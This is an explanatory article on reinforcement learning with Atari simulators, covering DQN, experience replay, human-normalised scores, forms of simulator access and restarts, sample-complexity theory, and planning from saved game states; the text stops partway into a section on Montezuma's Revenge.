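# How simulator access and self-generated experience shape what reinforcement-learning agents learn

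## Simulators, episodes and the Atari benchmark

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error rather than from a list of correct answers. Each time the agent takes an action, its surroundings change and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring in more reward.

A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by acting, and it usually needs a lot of data. Most researchers therefore train it in a simulator, at least at first. A simulator is a program that replaces the real task, taking an action from the agent and returning the next observation and reward. It might simulate a robot arm or a website. In hundreds of papers, it has simulated the Atari 2600, a home video game console from 1977.

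### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced ALE, the software that turned the console into a research tool. ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator that reproduces the Atari hardware in software. The hardware is simple. The console has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, and a typical cartridge holds two to four kilobytes of game code. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 colours. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the button pressed, which makes 18 possible actions. Most games leave many of these unused, and the *Atari* documentation for Gymnasium, a library that packages environments like these for researchers, describes a reduced set of actions for each game. Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, needs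 only left, right, a button to release the ball, and doing nothing.

ALE adds a layer on top of the emulator that reads each game's score and detects when the game is over. The reward is usually the change in score from one frame (one emulated screen) to the next. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. In ALE, it begins on the first frame after a reset and stops when the game ends or a preset number of frames runs out. The frame limit exists because in games like Tennis, an agent could avoid ever losing a point by refusing to serve.

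*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using old console games: they differ enough to require general competence, people find them challenging, and outside companies wrote them, so researchers could not design them to favour a particular method. The games also have quirks that a researcher's own toy version would lack. For example, Bellemare and colleagues found that predicting exactly where the paddle will go in Atari Pong requires knowing the last 18 actions.

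The emulator is deterministic in almost all games, so the same actions from the start always produce the same result. To add randomness, Machado and colleagues introduced an option called sticky actions, which makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one. ALE can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later, but the agent described below does not use this feature.

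### States, returns and Q-values

The state, together with the next action, determines what can happen next. In Atari, the state is the emulator's internal condition. The agent normally sees only the screen, which is its observation. A single screen omits part of the state, such as which way the ball is moving in Breakout. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations. It may always choose the same action for a given observation, or it may assign a probability to each action.

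The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. For learning, most Atari agents use a discounted version, in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a point scored a hundred decisions from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now. Researchers still judge the finished agent by its undiscounted score, though Machado and colleagues note that agents tend to do better on it when they train on the discounted one. They also warn that score is an imperfect measure of how well an agent plays, since in some games it can loop forever collecting small rewards and ignore what a person would consider the goal.

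An action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return expected after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. An agent with the Q-values of the best possible policy, written Q*, could play perfectly by picking the action with the highest value in each state. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards.

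Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns that relation into a learning rule. The agent starts with arbitrary guesses. After each action it compares its old guess with a slightly better-informed one and moves part of the way across. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, write out the update, which in simplified notation is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

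In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has landed in, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the guess moves. Suppose the current guess for "left" is 2.0, moving left breaks a brick for a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 3.0. The better-informed guess, or target, is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to about 2.2. The target itself contains a guess, so the agent is correcting one estimate with another. This works because every update also includes the reward the agent actually received.

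Q-learning converges to the right values if it uses a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, the agent keeps visiting every pair, and the step size shrinks towards zero. Atari games have too many states for such a table. The console's memory alone has 1,024 bits, which allow more than 10³⁰⁰ settings, and even the small fraction that occur in real games are too many to list. The alternative is function approximation, which estimates the values with a network or other fitted function. A network can apply what it has learned on one screen to similar screens it has not been trained on. However, the convergence guarantee no longer holds, and Q-learning with a fitted function can diverge, with its estimates moving further and further from the true values.

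### One turn of the DQN loop

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) showed that a neural network could learn to play Atari games from raw pixels. It introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, and tested it on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended this to 49 games, training a separate network on each with the same design and settings. The loop below shows the 2015 version playing Breakout.

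The agent shrinks each screen to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and stacks the last four, which is enough to show where the ball is heading. The network takes this stack and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with probability ε (epsilon) it picks at random, because it would never find out about the alternatives if it always took the top-rated action. Mnih and colleagues began with ε at 1, so that all play was random, lowered it to 0.1 over the first 2% of training and left it there.

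The emulator holds the chosen action for four frames, a practice called frame skip, and returns a new screen and a reward. DQN clips the reward, counting any gain as 1 and any loss as −1. This lets the same settings work across games with very different scoring, but the agent can't tell large gains or losses from small ones.

Next the agent stores what just happened as a transition, a record of the situation before, the action, the reward and the situation after. The transition goes into the replay buffer, which holds the most recent million. The agent draws its training batches from this buffer.

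After every four decisions, the program draws 32 transitions at random from the buffer, computes the Q-learning target for each, and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate. For a transition that ended the episode, the target is just the reward, since nothing comes afterwards. The targets come from an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes only at intervals. Without that delay, raising the estimate for one screen would often raise the estimates for the next screen too, and so move the target the network was trying to match. The loop runs 50 million times.

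A training episode of Breakout may be a whole game in one paper and a single ball in another, and the choice can affect learning. During training, Mnih and colleagues ended an episode at each lost life, although the game continues with the next ball. When Roderick and colleagues compared the two choices on Breakout, the agent with the lost-life signal improved much faster early on. The agent without it reached similar scores about halfway through training, but with more variance. In Seaquest, a more complicated submarine game, the signal helped throughout training. Machado and colleagues still recommend leaving it out, because it is game-specific information that a general agent should not need.

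### Why the agent remembers

Long-Ji Lin introduced this use of stored transitions, known as experience replay, in 1992. Its most obvious benefit is that an agent can learn from each transition more than once. DQN draws 32 stored transitions for every four new ones, so it uses each about eight times on average before the buffer discards it. Replay also lets the network train on transitions out of order. Consecutive screens of Breakout are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order would spend long stretches fitting a small part of the game.

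A further reason, peculiar to agents that learn by acting, is that the policy being trained determines which data arrive next. In ordinary supervised learning, a classifier that sorts photographs badly partway through training has no effect on the next photograph, whereas a Breakout agent's policy affects what it sees next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent that currently rates moving left as the best action, so its training data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, the data shift to the right as well. The agent can end up in a feedback loop in which its current estimates confine it to a narrow part of the game, and the data from that part sustain those estimates.

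The best-known Breakout strategy is to break the bricks at one side of the wall first, so that the ball slips through the gap and bounces around behind the wall, destroying bricks on its own. DQN learned to do this. Roderick and colleagues point out that the direction of a bounce makes no difference to the reward in the next second or two, because the ball will hit some brick either way. The benefit of aiming at the side comes much later. An agent that never happened to open a gap would have no transitions with the ball behind the wall in its buffer, and so no data from which to learn that getting the ball there is worthwhile.

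Replay reduces the swings by mixing recent data with older data, so each training batch reflects many past versions of the policy. DQN is therefore an off-policy learner, meaning that it can learn from data generated by other policies (here, its own earlier ones) and not only from on-policy data, which come from the policy currently being trained. Q-learning can use off-policy data because its target uses the value of the best next action, regardless of which action the agent actually took next.

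Replay seems to contribute a lot to DQN's performance. In the 2015 post *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis, two of DQN's developers, report that performance deteriorated severely when they switched replay off. Drawing uniformly from the buffer is probably not the best way to use it. The agent in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which draws some transitions more often than others, beat the uniform version on 41 of 49 games.

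Training can still be unstable. Roderick and colleagues describe Breakout agents that averaged over 400 points and then, after more training, only about 200. This happens partly because a network's value estimates can become more accurate while its policy gets worse. In their example, two actions have true values of 2 and 3. Estimates of 0 and 1 are both off by 2 but rank the actions correctly. Estimates of 2 and 1 are more accurate overall but lead the agent to choose the worse action.

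### Frames, steps and days of play

Atari papers have used "frame" for two different units, which complicates comparisons between their results. A frame can mean one emulated screen, and the console produces 60 of these a second. It can also mean a step, which is one decision by the agent. With a frame skip of four, each step covers four emulated screens, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second.

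The 2015 DQN paper appears to call steps "frames". Mnih and colleagues write that they trained for 50 million frames, "around 38 days of game experience". At 60 frames a second, 50 million frames would last only 9.6 days, but 50 million steps at 15 a second last 38.6 days, so the figure must count steps. Roderick and colleagues confirm this reading, as their reproduction ran for 50 million steps of four frames each. The million "frames" in the replay buffer are likewise a million steps, or about 18.5 hours of play. The 2013 paper reports training on 10 million frames but doesn't give the equivalent in days, so the total could be anywhere from just under two days of play to nearly eight.

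Later authors have tried to make the counting clearer. *Go-Explore* (2019), a paper about games in which rewards are hard to find, distinguishes "game frames", which the emulator produces, from "training frames", which the agent sees and acts on. Machado and colleagues advise counting skipped frames too, because how often an agent acts is a design choice and should not change the apparent size of its training set. They also advise against counting episodes, because in many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that learns early would collect more data from the same number of episodes. Frame skip varies as well. Bellemare and colleagues had their agents act every fifth frame, and Gymnasium has listed versions of the same game that hold each action for five frames or for a random number of frames from two to four.

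The customary training budget, then, is 200 million frames, or 50 million steps at four frames each. In real time:

200,000,000 frames ÷ 60 frames per second ≈ 3.33 million seconds ≈ 926 hours ≈ 38.6 days

Bellemare and colleagues reported that ALE could emulate up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console. At that rate, the same 200 million frames take about 9.3 hours. Training took far longer. When Roderick and colleagues ran the original DQN code on their own machines, training on a single game took about ten and a half days, and their faster version took about three. The emulator would have accounted for only a small part of either figure, since most of the computation went into running and updating the network. Frame skip saves time for the same reason, because emulating a frame takes much less computation than running the network to choose an action.

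### Human-normalised scores

Raw scores cannot be compared across games. A point in Pong is a rally won, while a good player of Seaquest scores tens of thousands. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which rescales each game so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1, or 100%:

(agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

Mnih and colleagues adopted this formula in 2015, but their 2013 paper already has the numbers needed to calculate it for seven games.

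| Game | Random play | Human | DQN (2013) | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

For Breakout the calculation is (168 − 1.2) ÷ (31 − 1.2), or about 5.6. The mean of the last column is 143%, well above human level, but the median is 53%. One game with a very high ratio can raise the mean substantially, so a reader who sees a single "human-normalised score" for a set of games should check whether it is the mean or the median.

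A score expressed as a percentage of human performance depends on the choice of human as much as on the agent. The expert in this table scored 28,010 on Seaquest, while a beginner whom Bellemare and colleagues had recorded earlier averaged 156. Measured against the beginner, the same DQN would score about 3,500% instead of 6%. Bellemare and colleagues doubted human comparisons in general, because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge that an agent starting from pixels lacks.

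In 2015, DQN was compared with a professional games tester, who used the same emulator with the sound off, could not pause or reload, and had about two hours of practice on each game. After the equivalent of 926 hours of practice on each game, DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's level on 29 of the 49 games. The normalised score compares how well the two play after practice and does not account for how much experience each needed to reach that level.

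### What can differ between simulators

DQN uses ALE only to start a game, submit actions, and receive screens and rewards. Simulators can differ in what they allow a learner to do, such as whether it can return to an earlier state or must start again from the beginning. They also differ in speed and in repeatability, meaning whether the same actions always lead to the same result. Some offer a single unchanging game, while others provide an endless supply of new levels. Simulators also differ in accuracy, meaning how closely they match the task they replace.

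## What a learner is allowed to ask of a simulator

*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) points out that most reinforcement-learning algorithms, like DQN, are trained in a simulator but interact with it as though it were the real world. They therefore make little use of what the simulator offers beyond ordinary play. How much an agent loses this way depends on what else the simulator allows and on what the learner can assume about the task before it starts.

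### Forms of access

The definitions below follow Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on the theory of how much data an agent needs.

| Access | What the learner can request | Atari emulator | Physics engine | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Nothing more; it has a set of recorded transitions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Online access | An episode from the starting state, under any policy | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly |
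| Local access | The same, or an episode from any state it has already visited | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restarts from a given distribution (μ-resets) | An episode from the starting state, or from a state drawn from a distribution μ that someone has supplied | If someone supplies saved games | If someone supplies configurations | Roughly, from varied starting poses |
| Combined access (hybrid resets) | Local access and μ-resets together | As above | As above | No |
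| Generative model | One transition from any state and action, visited or not | Not in practice | Only for valid configurations | No |

Local access is easy to provide in most simulators, because a program can save the simulator's whole state and load it again. A generative model is harder to provide, because the learner has to specify the state it wants. Yin and colleagues give the examples of a simulated robot arm, where the learner would need to know which positions and velocities are physically possible, and a video game, where it would need to know which images are real frames. A program could write any values it liked into the Atari's memory, but most would not correspond to any position in the game. With a physical robot, an engineer can return the arm to a starting pose, or to a range of poses, but can't put a falling cup back in mid-air at the same speed.

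These forms of access can be only partly ranked by what they allow. Local access includes online access, since the learner can choose never to reload. A generative model includes local access, since the states it covers include those already visited. Combined access includes both local access and μ-resets, but neither it nor a generative model includes the other. With a generative model, the learner can query any state but still has to work out which states are worth querying. μ supplies that information, which a learner cannot always reconstruct from queries. The fixed dataset allows the least, because the learner can't fill any gaps in it.

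Li counts a single transition as one sample for a dataset or a generative model, and an episode as one sample for the other forms. An episode of H decisions contains H transitions, so comparing sample counts between the two can be off by a factor of H. Theorists usually ignore this factor because the differences that interest them are far larger.

### A lock with 20 positions

In a combination lock problem with 20 positions in a row, the agent has four actions at each position. One moves it to the next position, and the other three drop it into a dead end, where it can no longer earn a reward. The only reward comes from getting through the last position.

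An agent that plays at random opens the lock with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. At a thousand episodes a second, the first success would take about 35 years on average. If its estimates start at zero, Q-learning would not help, because all its targets stay at zero until the first reward, and the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another.

With local access, the agent can instead save the game at the furthest position it has reached, try an action, and reload if the action fails. This takes at most four trials at each position, so at most 80 for the whole lock.

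This comparison makes restarts look better than they are, because it sets them against random play. If the agent can recognise each position and remember which actions it has tried there, it can start every episode from the beginning, repeat the moves that worked, and then try an untested one. This also takes at most 80 episodes, but they are longer because the agent has to return to the furthest position each time. The total is at most 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840 moves, instead of 80. So restarts save a factor of about ten, while directed exploration has already saved a factor of more than ten billion. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) makes the same point about the classic version of the lock. An agent can easily solve it from the start by following the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means treating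 an untried action as if it might lead to a high reward.

Restarts save more if the walk back is unreliable. If each correct move had a one-in-ten chance of slipping into the dead end, only about one attempt in seven would get back to position 20, whereas a reloaded game would start there every time.

Yin and colleagues used a very similar problem called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row at a time, going left or right. It earns a reward of 1 only if it goes right at every row, and it receives a small penalty for each move to the right. On a grid with 50 rows, random play succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ episodes. They compared four agents with and without restarts. With restarts, an agent began one episode in ten from the corner and the rest from whichever saved state and action it was most uncertain about.

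Without restarts, only one of the four agents earned noticeably more than zero within 300,000 simulator queries. That agent uses a form of directed exploration, training several networks and letting a different one choose the actions in each episode. Two of the three agents that failed also had directed exploration, in the form of a bonus for unfamiliar actions, which suggests that the 80-episode strategy is harder to carry out with a neural network than in theory. With restarts, all four agents did much better. But restarts made little difference to the two Q-learning agents when the task was to swing up and balance a pole and rewards came often.

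### When the states fit in a table

The lock is easy because its states fit in a short table. Theorists now know almost exactly how much data a learner needs for problems like this, but they settled the main cases only very recently, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026).

Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, set out the result for a generative model. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. The learner wants a policy whose expected discounted return is within ε of the best possible from every state. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of transitions it needs is:

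|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

The learner can achieve this simply by querying every state-action pair equally often, recording how frequently each next state follows, and computing the best policy for the estimated model (the proof adds a tiny random amount to each reward). No method can do substantially better on the hardest problems of a given size.

The factor |S||A| is the number of entries in the table. The learner has to sample each one, because in the worst case it can learn nothing about one entry from another. For the lock, |S||A| is about 80, and one sample of each entry is enough because the lock's moves are deterministic.

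The factor 1/ε² comes from sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the permitted error takes four times as much data.

The remaining factor is the cube of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future decisions that matter. When γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 and its cube is a million. The factor grows so quickly because errors in the estimated model add up over the whole horizon, and because longer horizons allow larger returns, which are harder to estimate. A crude calculation gives a fourth power, but the true power is three because random variation cannot be at its greatest at every step of the same episode.

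The amount of data plain Q-learning needs does grow with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). Chi and colleagues explain that this is a limitation of the algorithm, not just of the proofs. With γ at 0.99, Q-learning can need about a hundred times as much data as the simple method above. It takes the maximum over several noisy estimates, and the largest is often one that happens to be too high. If there is only one action, there is no maximum to take, and the extra factor disappears.

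A similar result for online access confirms that the objection about the lock holds generally. Chi and colleagues describe an algorithm called MVP, which begins every episode at the start and explores optimistically. In episodes of H decisions, its average shortfall from the best policy drops below ε after about |S||A|H³/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms. This number grows with the size of the table and the cube of the episode's length, but not exponentially. A learner can therefore manage without restarts as long as the states fit in a table.

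The formula is of little use for Atari, where |S| could be as large as 2¹⁰²⁴, one state for each setting of the console's memory. With 18 actions, γ at 0.99 and ε at 1 (when returns can reach 100), each state needs about 18 million samples, so the customary 50 million training steps would cover fewer than three states. In a deterministic emulator, one sample of each state-action pair would be enough, and the same 50 million steps would cover about 2.8 million states, still a negligible fraction of 2¹⁰²⁴.

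DQN nevertheless learns to play Breakout well in 50 million steps. The theorem covers the worst case, a table in which no state is related to any other, and it requires good play from every state. DQN only has to handle the states that come up in play, and its network generalises between them.

In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng introduced another approach, sparse sampling, in which the agent plans afresh at every decision. It simulates each action a few times from its current state, then does the same from each state it reaches, down to a chosen depth. It then works backwards through this tree, averaging over chance outcomes and taking the best action at each point. The amount of simulation doesn't depend on how many states exist, but it grows exponentially with the depth. For the lock, the full tree has 4²⁰ branches, the same 1.1 trillion as before. In Breakout, with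 four actions and 15 decisions a second, looking one second ahead takes about a billion branches for a single decision, and the benefit of tunnelling through the side of the wall comes later than that.

Li brings these costs together in a "no free lunch" theorem. If a learner has to find the best policy in some set, and can assume nothing else about the task, then even with a generative model the number of samples it needs in the worst case is at least on the order of 1/ε² times the smallest of three numbers:

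- |A|ᴴ, the number of possible action sequences in an episode. The learner can play at random and judge each policy by the episodes that happen to match it.
- |S||A|, the size of the table.
- The number of policies in the set. The learner can try them one at a time.

All three methods work with online access alone, and the best of them comes close to the theoretical minimum. So restarts, and even a generative model, can help very little unless the learner knows something more about its task.

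### Restarts with a fitted value function

In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) identified one kind of knowledge that is enough. Their results concern function approximation, where the learner has to find a good Q-function in a class of candidates, such as all those a particular network can represent.

The first assumption, realizability, is that the class contains Q*, the Q-function of the best policy. The second is that the task has low coverability: for each step of an episode, there is a fixed distribution over states and actions such that no policy reaches any state-action pair with more than C times the probability the distribution assigns it, where C is fairly small. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution. Suppose a noisy camera films the lock, so that every picture is different. The number of possible pictures is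 effectively unlimited, but C is at most 84, which is the number of underlying situations (20 positions and the dead end) times the four actions.

Local access helps because it solves the double-sampling problem. To test a candidate Q-function, the learner compares its value for an action with the Q-learning target, which is the reward plus the value of the next state. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Ignoring discounting, the action's correct value is 5. But the target in any one trial is either 0 or 10, so a candidate with the correct value still has a squared difference of 25. A learner that selects candidates by squared difference may therefore reject the correct one in favour of a wrong one whose predictions vary less.

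The remedy is to average many outcomes of the same action in the same state before squaring. With 100 outcomes, the squared difference for the correct candidate falls to about 0.25. A learner with local access can get those outcomes by reloading that state, but one with online access may never see the same state twice.

Earlier algorithms for online access worked around this problem by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that applying one Bellman update to any candidate in the class must produce a result that is also in the class. This assumption is much stronger than realizability. A larger network may still not satisfy it, because each additional candidate has its own update that the class must contain.

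The problem doesn't arise in a fully deterministic game, because a single outcome is already the average. Sticky actions add randomness, so the problem returns, and the program must draw new random numbers after each reload or it will get the same outcome again.

Mhammedi and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called SimGolf, which repeats the following steps:

1. From the candidates still in play, choose the one that predicts the highest return from the start.
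2. Play one episode, always taking the action that this candidate rates highest.
3. Go back to each state in the episode, repeat the action taken there many times, and average the results.
4. Discard every candidate whose values are too far from these averages over all the data so far.

An optimistic candidate is useful whether or not it is right. If it is right, the agent plays well, and if it is wrong, the episode tends to produce the evidence against it. The number of episodes needed is at most about:

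H⁵ C² log(N/δ) / ε⁴

where N is the number of candidates and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The number of states does not appear, and the number of candidates appears only through its logarithm, so the class can be very large. The result also covers tasks in which much of what the agent sees is irrelevant and beyond its control, such as traffic moving behind a robot's workspace. Mhammedi and colleagues gave the first proof that such tasks are learnable in general with local access.

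SimGolf is impractical because no one knows how to carry out its first step efficiently for a large class. A second algorithm, RVFS, avoids that step. It keeps a small collection of saved states and actions, plays onwards from them, and tests whether its value estimates are accurate in the states it reaches. When the test fails in a state, it adds that state to the collection and refits its estimates. Go-Explore also returns to saved states, but it chooses them by rules designed for particular games.

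RVFS needs stronger assumptions. Coverability has to hold in a stricter form, which limits how likely any single action is to lead to a state that the distribution rarely includes. The learner also needs one of the following:

- a class containing the best policy's state values and another containing the policy itself, in a task where the best action beats every alternative by a fixed margin in every state; or
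- a class containing the values of every possible policy, together with a class of policies that contains the best one-step improvement on any policy.

The proven bound on the resources it needs includes H²³ and 1/ε¹³. For episodes of only 20 decisions, H²³ is already about 10³⁰. The proof establishes that the resources needed do not grow exponentially, but it gives no realistic estimate of training time.

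Mhammedi and colleagues proved that realizability and low coverability are enough with local access. By analogy with a known result for fixed datasets, they conjectured that the same assumptions are not enough with online access, but they did not prove it, so a better algorithm might still do as well without restarts.

### When the learner has only a class of policies

Many agents directly search a class of policies, such as those a network can represent, without estimating values. Agnostic policy learning aims to find a policy nearly as good as the best one in the class, without assuming that the class contains an optimal policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked whether restarts make this possible, and their first result is negative, even with a generative model.

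Their counterexample is a lock whose positions the agent cannot recognise. The agent chooses between two actions at each of H positions and earns a reward only for the full correct sequence. Each time it arrives at a position, it sees a screen drawn at random from a huge pool. For a lock of length 20, each position on the correct path has about a million screens, and the dead end that follows a mistake has about a trillion at each step. The agent almost never sees the same screen twice, and it can't tell from a screen whether it has already made a mistake.

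Saved states don't help here. The agent can reload any screen it has seen, but it doesn't know which screens lie on the correct path, so it can't restart from the furthest one. A generative model doesn't help either, because a screen picked at random belongs to the dead end about 999,999 times in a million. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that, for deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the class, the number of samples must grow exponentially with H.

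At first sight this contradicts the 2024 result. The lock has a coverability of only 2, and a generative model is stronger than local access. The policy class also satisfies a demanding condition called policy completeness: for any policy in the class, the class also contains the policy that takes the best action at each step, assuming the original policy takes over afterwards. Going through the premises of the 2024 theorem shows why there is no conflict:

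1. SimGolf requires local access. The lock problem allows this and more.
2. SimGolf requires low coverability. The lock has it.
3. SimGolf requires a class of Q-functions that contains Q*. In the lock problem the learner has only a class of policies, so it would have to construct such a class itself.
4. To be sure of including Q*, that class must allow for every way in which the screens might be divided between the correct path and the dead end. The number of candidates is then doubly exponential in H, growing roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴴ.
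5. SimGolf's cost depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The logarithm of a doubly exponential number is still exponential, so the 2024 theorem also gives an exponential bound for this lock.

The difference is the information the learner starts with. A policy specifies what to do on each screen, while a Q-function also specifies how much reward is still attainable from there. A learner with a small class of Q-functions that includes the right one therefore starts with a lot of information about which screens belong together. It can use this to tell which saved states are worth returning to.

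Restarts from a given distribution μ solve a different part of the problem, since they can place the agent on the correct path so that it doesn't have to find it. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, a 2003 algorithm, uses these restarts to learn backwards. It starts the agent just before the final decision and picks the policy that does best there, then moves back one step and repeats, keeping the policies already chosen for later steps fixed. This is efficient if μ has good coverage and the policy class satisfies policy completeness.

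Without policy completeness, μ-resets are not enough in general. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show this with another lock, which has a set of decoy positions that the agent can never reach from the real start. The decoys behave like the correct path except that the rewards for the final action are swapped, so the action rewarded on the correct path earns nothing on a decoy. A restart lands on the correct path a quarter of the time, on a decoy a quarter of the time, and otherwise in the dead end, which now gives a reward with probability 1/2. Every fixed sequence of actions then earns a reward exactly half the time. The correct sequence, for example, is always rewarded on the correct path, never on a decoy, and half the time in the dead end, so its chance of reward is 1/4 + 0 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. The agent therefore learns nothing by comparing sequences from these restarts and must search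 from the real start, which takes exponentially many episodes.

Adding local access removes this second obstacle, because the agent can now reload the same final screen and repeat the same action. The action that is rewarded on the correct path always earns a reward there, never earns one on a decoy, and earns one about half the time in the dead end. The agent can use these frequencies to sort the final screens into groups. It can then sort the screens one step earlier by which group they lead to, and continue back to the start.

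Krishnamurthy and colleagues turned this into a general algorithm, PLHR. It draws a limited number of screens from μ and uses reloads to build a small table that imitates the task. They call the table a policy emulator because it gives approximately the right return for every policy in the class. The learner then chooses the policy that scores best in the table. The number of samples is polynomial in the number of underlying states, H and the other quantities involved, and it depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. PLHR works for any policy class, including one that doesn't contain an optimal policy.

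The proof covers only tasks in which a limited number of underlying states produce all the screens and each screen identifies its state. Both locks meet these conditions. Someone also has to supply the distribution μ, which must give enough weight to every state that a single action might lead to. For an Atari game, μ could come from positions saved while a person plays.

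## Restarting games from saved states

Bellemare and colleagues built ALE with commands for saving and restoring the emulator's state so that researchers could study planning, in which an agent tries actions from a saved position before committing to one. Others later used the same commands during training to start episodes in parts of a game that the agent would rarely reach by itself.

### Search before every move

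The simplest planner saves the game, tries every sequence of actions up to a certain length, and restores the save after each one. Then, in the real game, it takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. With 18 actions and a decision every five frames, 100,000 simulation steps let it look about four decisions ahead (18⁴ is roughly 105,000), or a third of a second of play. In Seaquest, the agent has to pick up a swimmer and return to the surface before its air runs out, which takes far longer.

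Monte Carlo tree search spends its budget less evenly. It plays many simulated continuations from the saved position, records how each turned out, and steers later ones towards actions that have done well. A common version, UCT, gives each action this score at each position in the search:

average return so far + √(ln n / nₐ)

Here n is the number of continuations that have passed through the position, and nₐ is the number that took action a there. After 100 continuations, an action tried 50 times gets a bonus of 0.30, and one tried 5 times gets 0.96. A rarely tried action therefore gets another try unless its average is clearly worse.

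Bellemare and colleagues compared both planners, UCT and exhaustive search, with pre-DQN learning agents and simple baselines on 55 games. On Asterix, UCT scored 290,700, compared with 2,136 for exhaustive search and 987 for the best learning agent. On 49 games, at least one planner beat every learning agent and baseline. Four of the six exceptions were Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, where rewards are so rare that the search often reaches none within its horizon and can't distinguish good actions from bad. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 seconds per decision and around 15 hours for a five-minute game.

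A planner that restores saved states also has information a player lacks. Some games keep a random number seed in the console's memory. A save includes that seed, so the planner can predict exactly what a supposedly random enemy will do next.

In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014) used a slow planner to train a fast network. For most games, their UCT planner simulated 10,000 continuations per decision, which took seconds. A network with DQN's architecture then learned to predict the planner's choice from the last four screens. The trained network chose an action in about 0.0001 seconds and did not need saved states.

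The network makes mistakes that the planner would not, so it can reach situations that never came up in the planner's games. Guo and colleagues therefore had the planner play only the first 200 of 800 training games. The partly trained network played the rest, while the planner computed the action it would have taken at each step. Compared with training on 800 planner games, this raised the average score from 175 to 215 on Breakout and from 2,273 to 2,701 on Seaquest, but made almost no difference on Pong or Space Invaders.

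| Game | DQN (2013) | Network trained on the planner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 |

The network beat the 2013 DQN on six of the seven games, although the planner it learned from had used far more simulated play than DQN. Playing without saved states, the network scored 83% as much as the planner on Seaquest but only 28% as much on Space Invaders. Some of this gap probably exists because the planner could simulate exactly what would happen next, which a network can't learn to do from screens.

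In board games, few people object to search before each move, because the rules are public and a human opponent can think ahead too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches with the exact rules of each game. Its network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. The search results then become training data for the network. Guo and colleagues' planner stayed the same throughout, whereas AlphaZero's search improves along with its network. As Yin and colleagues note, programs of this kind still need the simulator when they play. Without it, AlphaZero would have only its network's immediate judgement. (MuZero, a later program, searches with a model it has learned.)

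### Training backwards from a demonstration

Agents can also use saved states only during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores underground chambers full of traps. Reaching the first key takes a long series of correct moves down ladders and a rope, over a rolling skull and up another ladder. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

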